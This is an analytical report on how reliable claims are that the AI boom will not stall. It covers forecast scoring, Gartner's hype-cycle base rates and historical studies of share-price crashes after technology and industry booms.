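# How reliable are confident claims that a technology boom will not stall?

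## What the claim says and how to make it checkable

A technology boom is a period in which attention to a technology, money for it, or its use grows much faster than before. Examples include railways in Britain in the mid-nineteenth century and internet companies in the United States in the late 1990s. During most booms, somebody argues that this one will escape what usually happened to the others because it has some feature that they lacked. Investors call this the "this time is different" argument, usually as a warning. But some booms do outlast their sceptics, so the warning alone is not enough to reject a particular claim. It helps to know how often that happens and whether anyone could have predicted it.

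The current case is artificial intelligence (AI). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, made a typical claim about it in April 2026. "The skeptics keep predicting walls. And they keep being wrong," Suleyman (2026) wrote in *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time*. His evidence is computing power. The computation that goes into training a leading model has grown about a trillionfold since 2010, from roughly 10¹⁴ operations to more than 10²⁶, and he expects something like another thousandfold rise in "effective compute" by the end of 2028. (Effective compute is raw computation multiplied by the gains in how efficiently programs use it.)

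It is hard to say what would prove him wrong, because hitting a "wall" could mean that expectations of AI collapse, investment in it falls, the models stop improving, or people and firms stop adopting them.

### Four things that can stall

In this report, a stall means a marked and lasting slowdown in expectations, investment, technical performance or adoption, each of which needs its own measure.

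Investor surveys are an adequate measure of expectations. Bank of America polls professional fund managers every month and reports their net overweight in technology, which is the share who hold more technology stock than their benchmark minus the share who hold less. This figure fell from 37% in October 2026 to 12% in November, according to HedgeCo's report *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). In the same poll, 34% of managers named an AI bubble as the chief risk to the world economy, up from 23% a month earlier, according to the Russian daily Kommersant's article *Bank of America* (2026).

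Investment is the money that companies actually spend, above all the capital spending of the "hyperscalers", the handful of firms that run the largest data centres. The Bank of America poll can mislead here because it measures expectations. It found that 52% of managers expect at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months, but investment stalls only if the spending itself slows. That could happen for reasons unrelated to demand. *最新深度访谈，黄仁勋透露了哪些关键信息？*, by the Chinese business commentator 砺石 (2026), summarises an October 2026 interview with Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. It reports that companies have announced demand for about 50 gigawatts of AI chips for the coming year, while the land, power and buildings expected to be available can support only 35 to 40.

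Technical performance is what the technology can do, or the resources it needs to do a given task. Suleyman cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. If performance stalled, this halving time would get longer.

One rough measure of adoption is what customers pay. The investor Brad Gerstner, who interviewed Huang, estimated that the leading AI laboratories and some related companies would take in about $200 billion in 2026. He thought that figure had to reach $400 billion in 2027 and $800 billion in 2028 for the industry's capital spending to make financial sense. If revenue instead grew by half each year, it would reach $450 billion in 2028. That would be rapid adoption in almost any other industry, but investment could still stall because revenue would be more than two-fifths below the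 $800 billion Gerstner thinks is needed.

A similar split appeared in November 2026. Nvidia's market value had fallen by nearly 40% since October, according to Thompson (2026) in *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?*, while the price of renting one of its H100 chips had risen by more than 50% since the previous December. Expectations had dropped steeply, but demand for computing apparently had not. The comparison is loose because the two figures cover different periods, and a high rent can reflect scarce chips as well as strong demand. The shares also fell partly for reasons other than doubts about AI, since Thompson listed Huang's resignation and rising borrowing costs among the causes. Still, a claim made in September that AI "will not stall" was by then wrong if it referred to expectations and, so far, right if it referred to demand for computing.

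Huang's answer to talk of a bubble is a claim about investment. He argued that about a third of the demand for computing comes from older kinds of work, such as physics simulation and fraud detection, which would grow by 30 to 40% a year even if no AI laboratory existed, and that the laboratories account for only 25 to 30% of demand. All of that could be true even if the models had stopped improving. Suleyman's claim, by contrast, is about computation, which could keep growing on his schedule while the people who paid for it lost their money.

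### Putting the claim in a form that can be scored

Scoring a forecast requires a quantity, a threshold, a date and a probability. Suleyman's forecast of a thousandfold rise by the end of 2028 comes fairly close to meeting these requirements. By his own figures, it also does little more than extend the recent trend. Training computation has grown about fivefold a year, and the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, which makes programs about 2.8 times as efficient each year. Together, these give a fourteenfold rise a year, or roughly 1,400-fold between April 2026 and the end of 2028. The forecast therefore quantifies "no stall" but is not evidence that a stall won't happen. It also combines spending and performance into one figure, so rapid growth in one could hide a slump in the other.

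A cleaner version keeps to performance alone:

> There is an 80% probability that, by December 31, 2028, reaching a fixed level of performance on a named test will require at most one tenth of the computation it required in April 2026.

The threshold and the 80% are invented for illustration; Suleyman offers neither. One would also have to name the test and who does the measuring in advance. But the statement can now turn out to be false, and we can check whether it has with arithmetic.

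| Halving time after April 2026 | Computation still needed, end of 2028 | Computation still needed, end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (the trend Suleyman cites) | 1/17 | 1/48 |
| 12 months | 1/6.6 | 1/13 |
| 18 months | 1/3.5 | 1/5.6 |

If the trend holds, the statement comes true with room to spare, but if the halving time lengthens to a year, it fails. At that slower pace, it would still have come true with a threshold of one fifth or a deadline one year later. With both changes, one fifth by the end of 2029, it comes true even in the bottom row, where progress runs at less than half its former pace. A hostile judge could instead choose one twentieth by the end of 2028, and the claim would fail even if nothing had slowed down. The terms therefore have to be set in advance, including how much of a slowdown counts as a stall.

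Whether a forecast that a boom will last proves right can depend on the date it gives. In November 1996, when the American economy had been expanding for 67 months, the investor Howard Marks, co-founder of Oaktree Capital, collected the reasons people were giving for why it need not stop. In *Will It Be Different This Time?* (1996), he quoted a newspaper report of a "new consensus" that the business cycle had been tamed, and the chairman of the oil company Amoco, who saw no reason why the recovery could not last until the turn of the century. The next recession began in March 2001, so the chairman was right, although the consensus he seemed to share was wrong.

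The probability matters because a forecaster who says 80% should be wrong one time in five. A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 99% scores almost 0 if the event happens and 0.98 if it does not, so the extra confidence improves the score only slightly when the forecaster is right and worsens it much more when the forecaster is wrong.

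Predictions of a stall also need to be checkable, and often they aren't. In *This Time It's Different*, Marks (2019) said yes when asked whether the United States was heading for a recession, and joked at his own expense that at least he could never be proved wrong. Plenty of people seriously warn of an AI crash in the same open-ended way. The fund managers come closer to a proper forecast because they specify an event (a hyperscaler announces a cut) and a deadline (six months). But their 52% is a share of respondents, not a probability, and would be the same even if every respondent were certain of their answer.

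### The phrase in finance

People were making this kind of claim before it had its current wording. On January 1, 1928, the president of the Pierce Arrow car company declared, "There will be no interruption of our present prosperity." His is one of several such remarks that Marks appended to his 1996 memo, the last of which President Hoover made on October 25, 1929.

The phrase "this time it's different" owes much of its fame to John Templeton, a mutual fund manager who called it the four most dangerous words in investing. His remark appeared in a *New York Times* article by Anise Wallace on October 11, 1987, which Marks quotes at length in the 2019 memo. Eight days after it ran, American share prices fell by 22% in a single day, and the article became a classic.

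Wallace also reported a concession that people repeat less often: even Templeton allowed that those who say things are different are right 20% of the time. That figure is an impression. The article gives it only in Wallace's paraphrase, with no list of cases, no period and no test of what being right would have meant. In a later passage that The Irrelevant Investor reproduced in *Broad observations about historic calculations are not a sufficient foundation*, Marks bet that the share is "a lot higher today" because technology has more influence. He may be right, but nobody can check, because there is no tally behind the original 20% to compare with a new figure. Marks had drawn a more durable lesson in 1996, that the hard part is knowing which times are the exceptions.

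The economists Reinhart and Rogoff (2009) supplied the large body of data behind the phrase in *This Time Is Different*, a history of financial crises in 66 countries over eight centuries. It covers government defaults, banking panics, high inflation and currency crashes. The first chapter separates crises defined by a numerical threshold, such as inflation, from those defined by an event, such as a default. Claims about AI need much the same discipline. In a 2008 paper of the same title, Reinhart and Rogoff suggested that the belief keeps returning because major defaults tend to come years or decades apart, long enough for policymakers and investors to mistake the quiet for a permanent change.

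That mechanism might well apply to technology, but the frequencies do not carry over. The subtitle of a review by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko describes the book as a study of "tech bubbles and other financial booms and busts" (Odlyzko, in *Book Review*), but the book's abstract does not mention technology. The book follows share prices around debt or banking crises. Reinhart and Rogoff also write that experts have claimed "this time is different" each time, but they mean the times that ended in a crisis. Those cases don't show how often people made the claim and no crisis followed.

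By late 2025 people were applying the argument to AI, and Marks (2025) again weighed it in *Is It a Bubble?*, which describes a technology that supporters say will change the world forever and that takes a sum of money "unlike anything in living memory" to build. Both features make the argument appealing, but they don't establish whether it is correct.

### Which past cases to count

Templeton's figure imitates a base rate, which is the share of past cases in some set that had a given outcome. The set is called the reference class. If 100 technologies had booms and investment stalled within ten years in 60 of them, the base rate of a stall within ten years in that class is 60%.

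The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "outside view" for forecasting that starts from such a number, and "inside view" for forecasting that starts from the details of the case at hand. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman gives the example of a team he put together to write a school curriculum. Its members expected to finish in about two years. One of them, a curriculum specialist, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had already known this when he guessed about two years. The work took eight years. A this-time-is-different argument is an inside view. It may be correct, but anyone making it has to start from the outside view's figure and justify moving up or down from there.

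A fair class includes the booms that nobody remembers as disasters. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, the business scholars Goldfarb and Kirsch explain why with racehorses. Even if every Triple Crown winner ate a lot of oats, that would be no reason to change a horse's diet without checking what the losers ate, because they may have eaten oats too. Goldfarb and Kirsch found no earlier study that systematically compared technology bubbles with occasions when a bubble might have formed and did not, so they examined 58 major innovations from between 1850 and 1970, whether or not speculation had followed.

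A harder problem is that one boom belongs to many classes at once, which philosophers call the reference-class problem. AI in 2026 is a major innovation, an industry whose shares had risen steeply, an enormous construction programme, a trend in computing performance, and a field that has had slumps before (the "AI winters"). These classes can give quite different base rates, and no rule picks out the correct one. People may also be tempted to narrow the class. Thompson, for example, sets the internet boom apart because its favourite stocks often traded at several hundred times their earnings, whereas Nvidia traded at less than 13 times its earnings in November 2026. That may be a good reason, but it is also an argument that this time is different, and anyone who excludes a case on such grounds has accepted the argument before testing it.

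Forecasters can partly address the problem of choosing a reference class. Specifying the kind of stall narrows the options, since past share prices are poor evidence about whether models will keep improving. Forecasters can also decide which cases belong in a class before looking at how those cases turned out. If two defensible classes give different rates, they can report both and treat the difference as a measure of ignorance.

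Once the claim can be scored and the reference classes are chosen, the first step is to count how often comparable booms stalled, separately for each kind of stall. The second is to ask how far a confident claimant should move that figure, given the track record of such people. The third is to test the reasons offered for treating this boom as an exception, and the fourth is to turn the result into a probability of a stall for each year ahead. Deciding what to plan for comes last, and for AI this includes how soon safety work must take effect.

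## How often expectations of a technology collapse, and how often they recover

Expectations are hard to count because nobody keeps an official record of them. The closest substitute is a set of charts that Gartner, an American business research firm, has published since 1995. Each chart places a few dozen technologies on one curve, the "hype cycle", along which expectations shoot up, collapse and then recover to a steady level. People can use the curve to argue that AI is due for a fall, or that any fall will be temporary.

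### The curve, stage by stage

The Gartner analysts Linden and Fenn described the stages in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (2003). A "technology trigger", such as a breakthrough or a public demonstration, attracts publicity when usually only laboratory prototypes exist. Press coverage grows and the first products go on sale, but they are expensive and hard to use. In 2002, for example, a Bluetooth headset cost $200, although its chip was likely to end up costing about $5. At the "peak of inflated expectations", start-ups crowd into the market, while most large companies look into the technology without acting.

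Then the faults of the early products become obvious. In the "trough of disillusionment", some trials fail publicly, journalists lose interest, and suppliers merge or close. Fewer than 5% of potential users have adopted the technology by then, but the surviving suppliers keep improving it. During the "slope of enlightenment", second- and third-generation products win more customers. The "plateau of productivity" begins once about 30% of intended users have adopted the technology.

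In the original model, expectations collapse before most people have used the product, so adoption can hardly stall because it has barely started. Linden and Fenn thought most technologies would follow this path because "the invariant in the equation is people, not the technology".

### Why the curve is hard to test

Gartner's analysts decide by consensus where each technology sits on the Hype Cycle. Early in the cycle they go mainly by the amount of hype, and later they give more weight to performance and adoption. They look at share prices, press mentions and enquiries from clients, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. Linden and Fenn give no formula for converting this evidence into a position, so outsiders can't check a placement by repeating the exercise.

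Some technologies don't move steadily along the curve. In 2024 Gartner moved cloud AI services back into the trough, a year after putting them on the slope. It blamed problems with capacity, reliability and fluctuating costs, according to THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024). Speech recognition was already on the slope in the first chart, in 1995, and only just reached the plateau ten years later, according to Virgin Media Business, which cites a retrospective by Gartner's analysts.

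The curve has no fixed timetable either. Linden and Fenn allowed five to eight years for a normal technology, two to four for a fast one and up to two decades for a slow one. Mark Raskino, who wrote a book about the curve with Fenn, gave a range of 10 to 30 years in The Irish Times. Gartner's page for its latest chart of AI agents, *2026年代理型AI技术成熟度曲线* (2026), gives three to five years as common. If a technology is still in the trough after eight years, the curve's defenders can call it slow rather than count it as evidence against the curve.

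Linden and Fenn also had a category for almost every technology that departed from the usual pattern. Instant messaging was "fast-track" because it had skipped the peak and the trough. "Ghost" technologies, such as interactive television, worked but found too few users. Others became "extinct" when a competitor overtook them, or disappeared into other products. "Phoenix" technologies, such as artificial intelligence, moved repeatedly between enthusiasm and disappointment. These are sensible descriptions of real outcomes, but once all of them are allowed, it is hard to think of a history that would contradict the model. The same report still calls the pattern of excitement and disillusionment "inevitable".

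### Counts from Gartner's own charts

In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany counted how many technologies had followed the curve as drawn, using two decades of Gartner's annual charts of emerging technologies. Of the more than 200 technologies on the charts, only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, had appeared early and then moved along the curve in anything like the expected order. More than 50 had appeared in only one year. Mullany also found that the charts had missed major technologies even as they were becoming mainstream, a point that the networking blog ipSpace.net highlighted in *Worth Reading* (2020). Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, said that Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well."

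*The Economist* extended his work in August 2024, in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*. It found that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, from excitement through disappointment to wide use. Of those that reach the disappointment stage, six in ten do not recover.

These are the closest thing to base rates for expectations, but they are rough, mainly because a technology can leave the chart after succeeding, after failing, or when Gartner renames it. Generative AI (programs that produce text, images or code) was on the emerging-technologies chart in 2020, but Gartner dropped it from the 2022 edition, months before ChatGPT came out. BigDATAwire's *AI Agents Debut Atop Gartner 2025 Hype Cycle for Emerging Tech* (2025) reports that it returned in 2023 and was gone again by 2025, along with seven other AI entries. Someone coding this record mechanically would count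 generative AI as an incomplete cycle, even though it is one of the fastest-spreading technologies in history.

The share of technologies that complete the cycle also depends on whether the count includes those that appeared on the charts in only one year. If 40 of 200 technologies completed the cycle, the share would be 20%, but excluding 50 that appeared only once, because nobody could have traced their path, would raise it to 27%. Because Gartner's analysts pick technologies that people are already talking about, the charts probably contain too few that spread quietly, which would make hype and disappointment look more common than they are.

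### Checking the curve against other data

Researchers have used news and search data to test whether attention moved as Gartner's charts indicated. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) followed the 46 technologies on Gartner's charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and a method of generating electricity from gasified coal), they compared the placements with the number of news articles and search requests. They wrote that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and urged Gartner to adopt a mathematical model so that its placements would be based on measurements.

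Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and again found "incongruences" with Gartner's reports. They still thought it worth looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries, though perhaps within other models of how technologies develop. The two studies share an author, so they are not fully independent, and three energy technologies are a small sample. The studies are stronger evidence against Gartner's method of placing technologies than against the general idea that hype comes and goes.

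Van Lente, Spitters and Peine compared three hyped technologies in *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013): telephone calls over the internet, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance at less extreme cold than earlier superconductors needed. The shape of the hype varied a great deal among them. How well a field coped with disappointment depended partly on how expectations at different levels interacted, for example whether people kept faith in the whole field when a particular project failed.

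Gene therapy also shows why a claim that technologies "do not rise again" should say when they were counted. A teenage volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial in 1999, and confidence in the field fell badly. American regulators first approved a gene therapy for an inherited disease in 2017. Someone counting in 2010 could reasonably have listed gene therapy among the technologies that never recovered. Some of *The Economist*'s six in ten may also recover after the count, which would make the true share that never recovers lower.

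### Fuel cells after the hype

A fuel cell makes electricity by combining a fuel, usually hydrogen, with oxygen, without burning the fuel. Around 2000, companies promised fuel cells for cars, laptops, and heating and powering buildings. Linden and Fenn classed fuel cells as a slow technology because hydrogen needed a new distribution network. They also listed tiny fuel cells for portable devices as an example of a technology that did not yet have usable products in 2003.

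By then the excitement about fuel cells for buildings had passed its peak. Ruef and Markard studied what followed in *What happens after a hype?* (2010). Press attention fell sharply after about 2001, and people expected the devices to take longer to be ready. Research and development continued nevertheless. Ruef and Markard argued that this was because the specific promises had failed, but the broader hope that fuel cells would help provide cleaner energy stayed fairly stable. Companies and research programmes had also built up commitments that a few years of bad press did not undo.

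In *The car industry and the blow-out of the hydrogen hype* (2010), Bakker compared the hydrogen prototypes that car manufacturers built with what they said about when customers could buy one. He concluded that the manufacturers had helped to inflate the hype, above all through their announcements of launch dates after 2000. They also made more modest statements, and may have chosen between the optimistic and modest ones according to what suited them at the time. By 2010 much of the excitement had moved to battery cars. A count of expectations therefore partly measures how the people selling a technology choose to talk about it.

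Japanese companies began selling fuel cells for homes in 2009, and Toyota launched a fuel-cell car in 2014. Neither has become a common product worldwide. Hydrogen then went through another round of hype, which an analyst quoted by the trade magazine H2-international said peaked in 2023 and reached its low point in 2026. Fuel cells have recovered if the test is having products on sale, but not if it is use by 30% of drivers. Research continued despite the loss of attention. However, this is only one technology, and it had support from governments that wanted cleaner energy for their own reasons. A field that depends on venture capital might not get through a trough so easily.

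### Bound to fall, or bound to recover?

If *The Economist*'s two figures refer to the same set of technologies, at least half of those technologies fell into the trough. About 20 of every 100 completed the cycle, so at least 20 must have climbed out of the trough. Only four in ten of those that fell in ever climbed out, so at least 50 must have fallen in. At most 50 avoided the trough, some because they spread without large swings in expectations and others because they faded from attention before disappointment could set in.

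That weakens the argument that disappointment is bound to come. A technology on these charts has at least an even chance of a slump in expectations, but a slump is far from certain. Anyone who is certain that expectations of AI will collapse needs evidence about AI in addition to the curve.

The opposite argument is less reliable. It accepts that expectations may collapse but treats the trough as a stage on the way to the plateau, and so as almost a good sign. By *The Economist*'s count, a technology in the trough has about a 40% chance of recovering. Giving every such technology a 90% chance would produce an average Brier score of 0.49, where lower is better. A forecast of 40% every time would score 0.24, and a forecast of 50% every time, which requires no knowledge, would score 0.25. The count is therefore very useful for correcting overconfidence, but it gives almost no help in predicting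 which technologies will recover.

The 40% figure also doesn't apply directly to AI, because many of the entries that Mullany and *The Economist* counted were narrow products or techniques. Generative AI already has an enormous number of users and is arguably much broader than most of them. Both are reasons to expect a better chance of recovery, but they are also "this time is different" arguments and need testing like any other.

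### What Gartner says for the curve

In Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, a presenter says that some technologies enter the trough and never come out, and that Gartner regularly reassesses whether a technology has become obsolete or been absorbed into something else. He describes the trough as the stage when people do the hard work of finding out what a technology is good for. Gartner's 2026 page on AI agents also says that "some fall off along the way".

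Linden and Fenn called the curve a "useful educational tool" and recommended other methods to companies deciding which technologies to put first. Its two lessons were that a company should not buy a technology because everybody is excited about it, or ignore one because everybody is disappointed. Both are good advice, regardless of how many technologies recover. But Gartner's people have also promoted the curve as a means of prediction. According to the review *A model for picking technology winners?*, Fenn and Raskino claim in their book to offer managers a proven way to anticipate the future of innovation in their industry. The curve doesn't provide one, because some technologies follow it, some skip it and some fall off it, and a manager cannot tell from the curve which of these will happen next.

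### Where Gartner puts AI

Generative AI was at the top of Gartner's AI chart in 2023. Its positions since then look like a typical descent, with AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) following it.

| Year | Generative AI | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Past the peak, close to the trough | Not on the emerging-technologies chart |
| 2025 | In the trough | At the peak on the AI chart, just short of it on the emerging-technologies chart |
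| 2026 | Coding assistants and similar applications on the slope | At the peak |

In August 2025, Gartner (2025) placed agents at the peak, and BigDATAwire (2025) reported that generative AI had reached the trough. In January 2026, a Gartner analyst said that AI as a whole would be in the trough "throughout 2026". By July, Gartner expected virtual assistants and generative AI applications to reach the plateau soon, according to *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026).

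These placements probably reflect the mood of Gartner's clients, who are mostly businesses buying technology, and are weak evidence about investment. The January remark came in a press release in which Gartner (2026) forecast that worldwide spending on AI would rise by 44% that year, to $2.52 trillion. In May, Gartner (2026) raised the forecast to 47% and $2.59 trillion. Spending can grow during the trough because technology suppliers do much of it, on chips and data centres, while many of their customers are still working out what to do with the product. Professional fund managers also still held far more technology stock than their benchmarks in October 2026, over a year after Gartner had put generative AI in the trough.

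Public data don't show much of a trough either. In *Unveiling the Generative AI boom*, Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez (2026) tracked venture capital, new companies, website visits, Google searches and news coverage. Esade, the business school where Lopez-Lopez is an associate dean, reports in *Has the AI hype peaked?* that the overall trend was upward, although media attention fluctuated and website traffic dipped in mid-2023, possibly because students were on holiday. Mora-López and colleagues call their study exploratory, and it came out before technology shares fell that autumn. Rising investment and traffic don't show that business customers are satisfied, since a company may use a product every day and still be disappointed with the returns. Searches and news coverage are a fairer test of hype, and they give little support to Gartner's placement.

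Mora-López and colleagues suggest that generative AI may skip parts of the curve because it reached individual users first, as a free product. Linden and Fenn had already listed simplicity and a rapid move from consumers to companies among the signs of a fast-track technology in 2003, though they classed artificial intelligence as a slow one.

Adoption also fits the original curve badly. More than half of the target market had adopted generative AI by May 2026, according to a summary of Gartner's chart by Hwang, a reporter at the South Korean outlet Digital Today. Yet Gartner put none of the chart's 30 technologies on the plateau, which begins at about 30% adoption in Linden and Fenn's scheme. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* put agents at the peak with 17% of organisations already using them, although the original scheme had almost no adoption at that stage. Either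 Gartner has changed what the stages mean or AI is spreading much earlier in the cycle than in the original scheme.

The survey behind the 17% is more useful than the placement because its respondents' expectations can be checked against later adoption. More than 60% of organisations expected to have deployed agents within two years, about three and a half times the 17%. Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, a forecast it repeated in October (Gartner, 2026). If 35% of organisations are using agents in 2028, adoption will have roughly doubled but will still be far below what organisations expected.

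## How often share prices crashed after technology booms

Share prices are a better record of expectations than Gartner's charts, because exchanges publish them and anyone can repeat a count of booms and crashes. Estimates of how often a boom ends in a crash range from about 4% to 80%, largely because researchers define the terms differently. Some studies cover a country's whole stock market, while others cover a single industry or technology. They also differ on how far prices must rise to count as a boom, and how far and how soon they must then fall to count as a crash.

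### The dot-com crash and the booms nobody remembers

The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, stood at 1,005 on August 9, 1995, the day the browser company Netscape first sold shares to the public. It peaked at 5,132 on March 10, 2000, and by September 23, 2002 it had fallen 77% to 1,185. Adjusted for inflation, it did not regain its peak until January 2018. The shares of 400 internet companies swung more sharply than the index, rising tenfold between the end of 1997 and March 2000 and then losing 80% in nine months.

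Goldfarb and Kirsch, who collected these figures, use the online toy shop eToys as their example. In February 2000 investors valued it at $7.7 billion, 35% more than the Toys "R" Us chain, which took in as much money in a day as eToys did in all of 1999. Thirteen months later eToys closed, with its shares at nine cents.

Starting from this case is a problem because it is famous for having crashed, and a base rate also has to count the booms that ended well. The financial historian Goetzmann (2015) complains in *Bubble Investing* that whenever prices rise, people cite the 1920s or the 1990s and forget those other booms. One of his examples is the Casa di San Giorgio, a Genoese financial institution whose share price doubled in 1602. An investor who sold in 1603 to avoid a crash would have missed a further 20-year boom and waited 80 years for the price to fall back to its old level.

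### Industries whose shares doubled

The Nobel-winning economist Eugene Fama doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested this in *Bubbles for Fama* (2018), using data on American industries from 1926 to 2014. They selected every industry whose shares had returned at least 100% over two years, beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points in those two years, and risen at least 50% over five years. The five-year condition excluded industries that were merely recovering from a slump. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more from any point in the next two years.

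They found 40 such run-ups since 1928, and 21 of them were followed by a crash. In an ordinary two-year period, an industry had a 14% chance of a crash, so the risk was almost four times as high after a doubling. Crashes were more common after larger rises, with a rate of 20% after a rise of 50%, not far above the ordinary risk, and 80% after a rise of 150%. The 80% figure rests on just 15 cases.

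The estimated chance of a crash also depends on how strictly one defines a run-up. When Greenwood and colleagues looked at every month and considered only an industry's lead over the market, a lead of 100 points meant about a 35% chance of a crash.

Yet selling after prices doubled would not clearly have been a good idea. On average, the 40 industries did about as well as the market over the next two years. The 21 that crashed lost an average of 42%, but the other 19 gained 46%. Even in the industries that crashed, prices rose another 30% before peaking about six months after they first met the definition. Computer hardware took the longest to peak. It met the definition in March 1999, more than doubled again over the next 17 months, and by March 2001 had fallen to 32% below its March 1999 level.

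The two-year limit makes the test demanding, because someone who called a bubble in 1996 could not cite the collapse in 2000 as proof of being right. Shares can also do very badly without counting as a crash. Textile shares lost 35% in the year after May 1946, which did not count, and an industry that lost 20% a year for four years might never count.

Many of the 40 run-ups had little to do with new technology, since the list includes tobacco, restaurants and coal. If we keep only cars, chemicals, electrical equipment, utilities, machinery, aircraft, drugs, instruments, electronics, and computer hardware and software, 17 run-ups remain, and nine of them crashed. That is again 53%, although someone else might choose the industries differently.

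The nine crashes belong to only three slumps, which began in 1929, 1937 and 2000. The eight run-ups that were not followed by a crash started on eight separate dates between 1939 and 1992. Counting each slump as one case would give three crashes in 11 cases. But this lower figure relies on hindsight, because an investor in March 1999 had no way to know that hardware, software and electronics would all fall together.

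Greenwood and colleagues repeated the test on 107 run-ups in 31 other countries between 1987 and 2012, and 53 ended in a crash. Many of these countries shared the same booms, including the dot-com boom, so the results are weaker independent confirmation than they seem. The ordinary risk of a crash was also higher abroad, at 24%, so a doubling in share prices only about doubled the risk.

Run-ups in share prices ended in crashes more often when volatility (the size of price swings) had increased, when companies were issuing many new shares, when price rises had accelerated, and when younger companies had gained most. Sales growth did not distinguish the run-ups that crashed from the others in the United States, though it had some predictive value abroad.

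### Whole stock markets

A national stock market contains many industries, and most of them are not booming at any one time. Goetzmann studied 41 national markets over periods between 1900 and 2014, including some that wars and revolutions had closed. He found 72 occasions when a market doubled within a calendar year. One year later, only three (4%) had lost half their value. After five years, 11 (15%) had lost at least half their value, while 19 had doubled again.

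He concludes that a boom makes a crash only slightly more likely. Across all years, about 2% of markets halved within a year and 6% were down by half after five years. Both risks roughly doubled after a market had doubled in one year, though the increase was small in percentage points. When he looked instead at markets that had doubled over three years, which added the American booms of the 1920s and 1990s, 10% had halved five years later.

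Goetzmann's method also misses crashes that were over by the time he checked. Finland's market doubled in 1999 and three years later stood at 44% of its 1999 level. By the fifth year it had climbed back to 67%, so he does not count it as a crash. Greenwood and colleagues define a crash as a fall of 40% from any high within two years. By that rule, 15 of the 72 markets in Goetzmann's list crashed, based on their year-end values. That is 21% rather than 4%, and monthly prices would probably add a few more.

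The remaining gap between 21% and 53% may exist partly because a national market spreads its risks across industries. Also, some of Goetzmann's booms were rebounds, such as the British market's doubling in 1975 after a terrible slump. The five-year condition in the industry study is meant to exclude such cases.

Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, examined only the American market, using a monthly price index of 100 large companies. They identified every month in which the index had risen by a given percentage over the previous three years, and checked whether the index then rose by the same percentage again within five years or lost all of its earlier gain.

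| Rise over three years | Months that qualified | Followed by another rise of that size | Followed by loss of the whole gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 394 | 144 | 50 |
| 75% | 158 | 30 | 29 |
| 100% | 65 | 7 | 10 |

The paper concludes that booms are more likely to lead to further booms than to full reversals. That is clearly true in the first row of the table, but further booms and full reversals are equally common after a 75% rise, and reversals are more common after a doubling.

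Neither pattern deserves much trust, as Goetzmann and colleagues warn. The months overlap, so a single event, such as the crash of October 1929, is counted repeatedly. The seven further doublings and ten reversals may each reflect only one or two episodes. The researchers advise treating precise odds from so few events as "anecdote, not evidence".

The paper also describes bubbles as "extremely rare", which is true of their frequency among all months. With ten reversals in roughly 2,700 months, a month picked at random has about a third of 1% chance of falling at the end of a doubling that later reverses. For somebody who already knows that prices have doubled, the relevant rate is ten reversals in the 65 months when that was true.

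Their work on industries is more informative because it covers many more booms. They applied Greenwood and colleagues' definition of a run-up, almost unchanged, to records from 1871 to 1938 and found 52 booms. They also extended the modern data to 2024 and found 48. In both sets, prices levelled off on average after the boom, as in the original study, and crashes were more common than usual. The older records are a valuable check because most of them predate the period that Greenwood and colleagues studied.

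### A sign of a crash, or only of bigger swings?

The finance professor Matthew Richardson suggested that volatility could explain the 53%. Volatile shares suffer large falls more often, whether or not anyone has overpaid for them. A price that has just doubled is probably volatile, so the run-up may be a sign of bigger swings in both directions.

In *Discussion of "Bubbles for Fama"*, Richardson starts with a price that moves at random with no upward trend. Over T years, its largest fall from a high averages σ√(πT/2), where σ is its annual volatility. The median American industry has a volatility of 26%, so over two years the formula gives 0.46 on a logarithmic scale, or a fall in price of about 37%. Richardson puts it at around 40%, or 33% if prices have a normal upward trend. By these estimates, the 40% fall that Greenwood and colleagues call a crash is close to the average largest fall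 for an ordinary industry over two years.

The record does not fully support that relaxed view, since industries suffered a 40% fall in only 14% of two-year periods. The formula is more persuasive for industries that have just boomed. If volatility rose from 26% to 33% and prices had no upward trend, they would fall by at least 40% in slightly more than half of all two-year periods. Almost exactly that share of the 40 run-ups were followed by such a fall, and prices after the run-ups were flat on average.

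Richardson also found that crashes were unusually common after large falls, as one would expect if volatility were responsible. Goetzmann's national markets fit this pattern. Of 76 markets that had halved in a year, five halved again in the next, a slightly higher share than among markets that had doubled, where three of 72 halved. These numbers are tiny, but they don't suggest that a crash is more likely after a large rise than after a large fall.

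The published version of *Bubbles for Fama* tests this idea. Greenwood and colleagues found that, among industries that had been equally volatile over the previous 12 months, those whose shares had doubled were still much more likely to crash. Adjusting for past volatility reduced the effect of a run-up only modestly. They also argued that if run-ups merely led to bigger swings, further booms should become more likely too, but the chance of gaining another 40% over the return on safe government debt fell from 20% after a rise of 50% to 13% after a rise of 150%.

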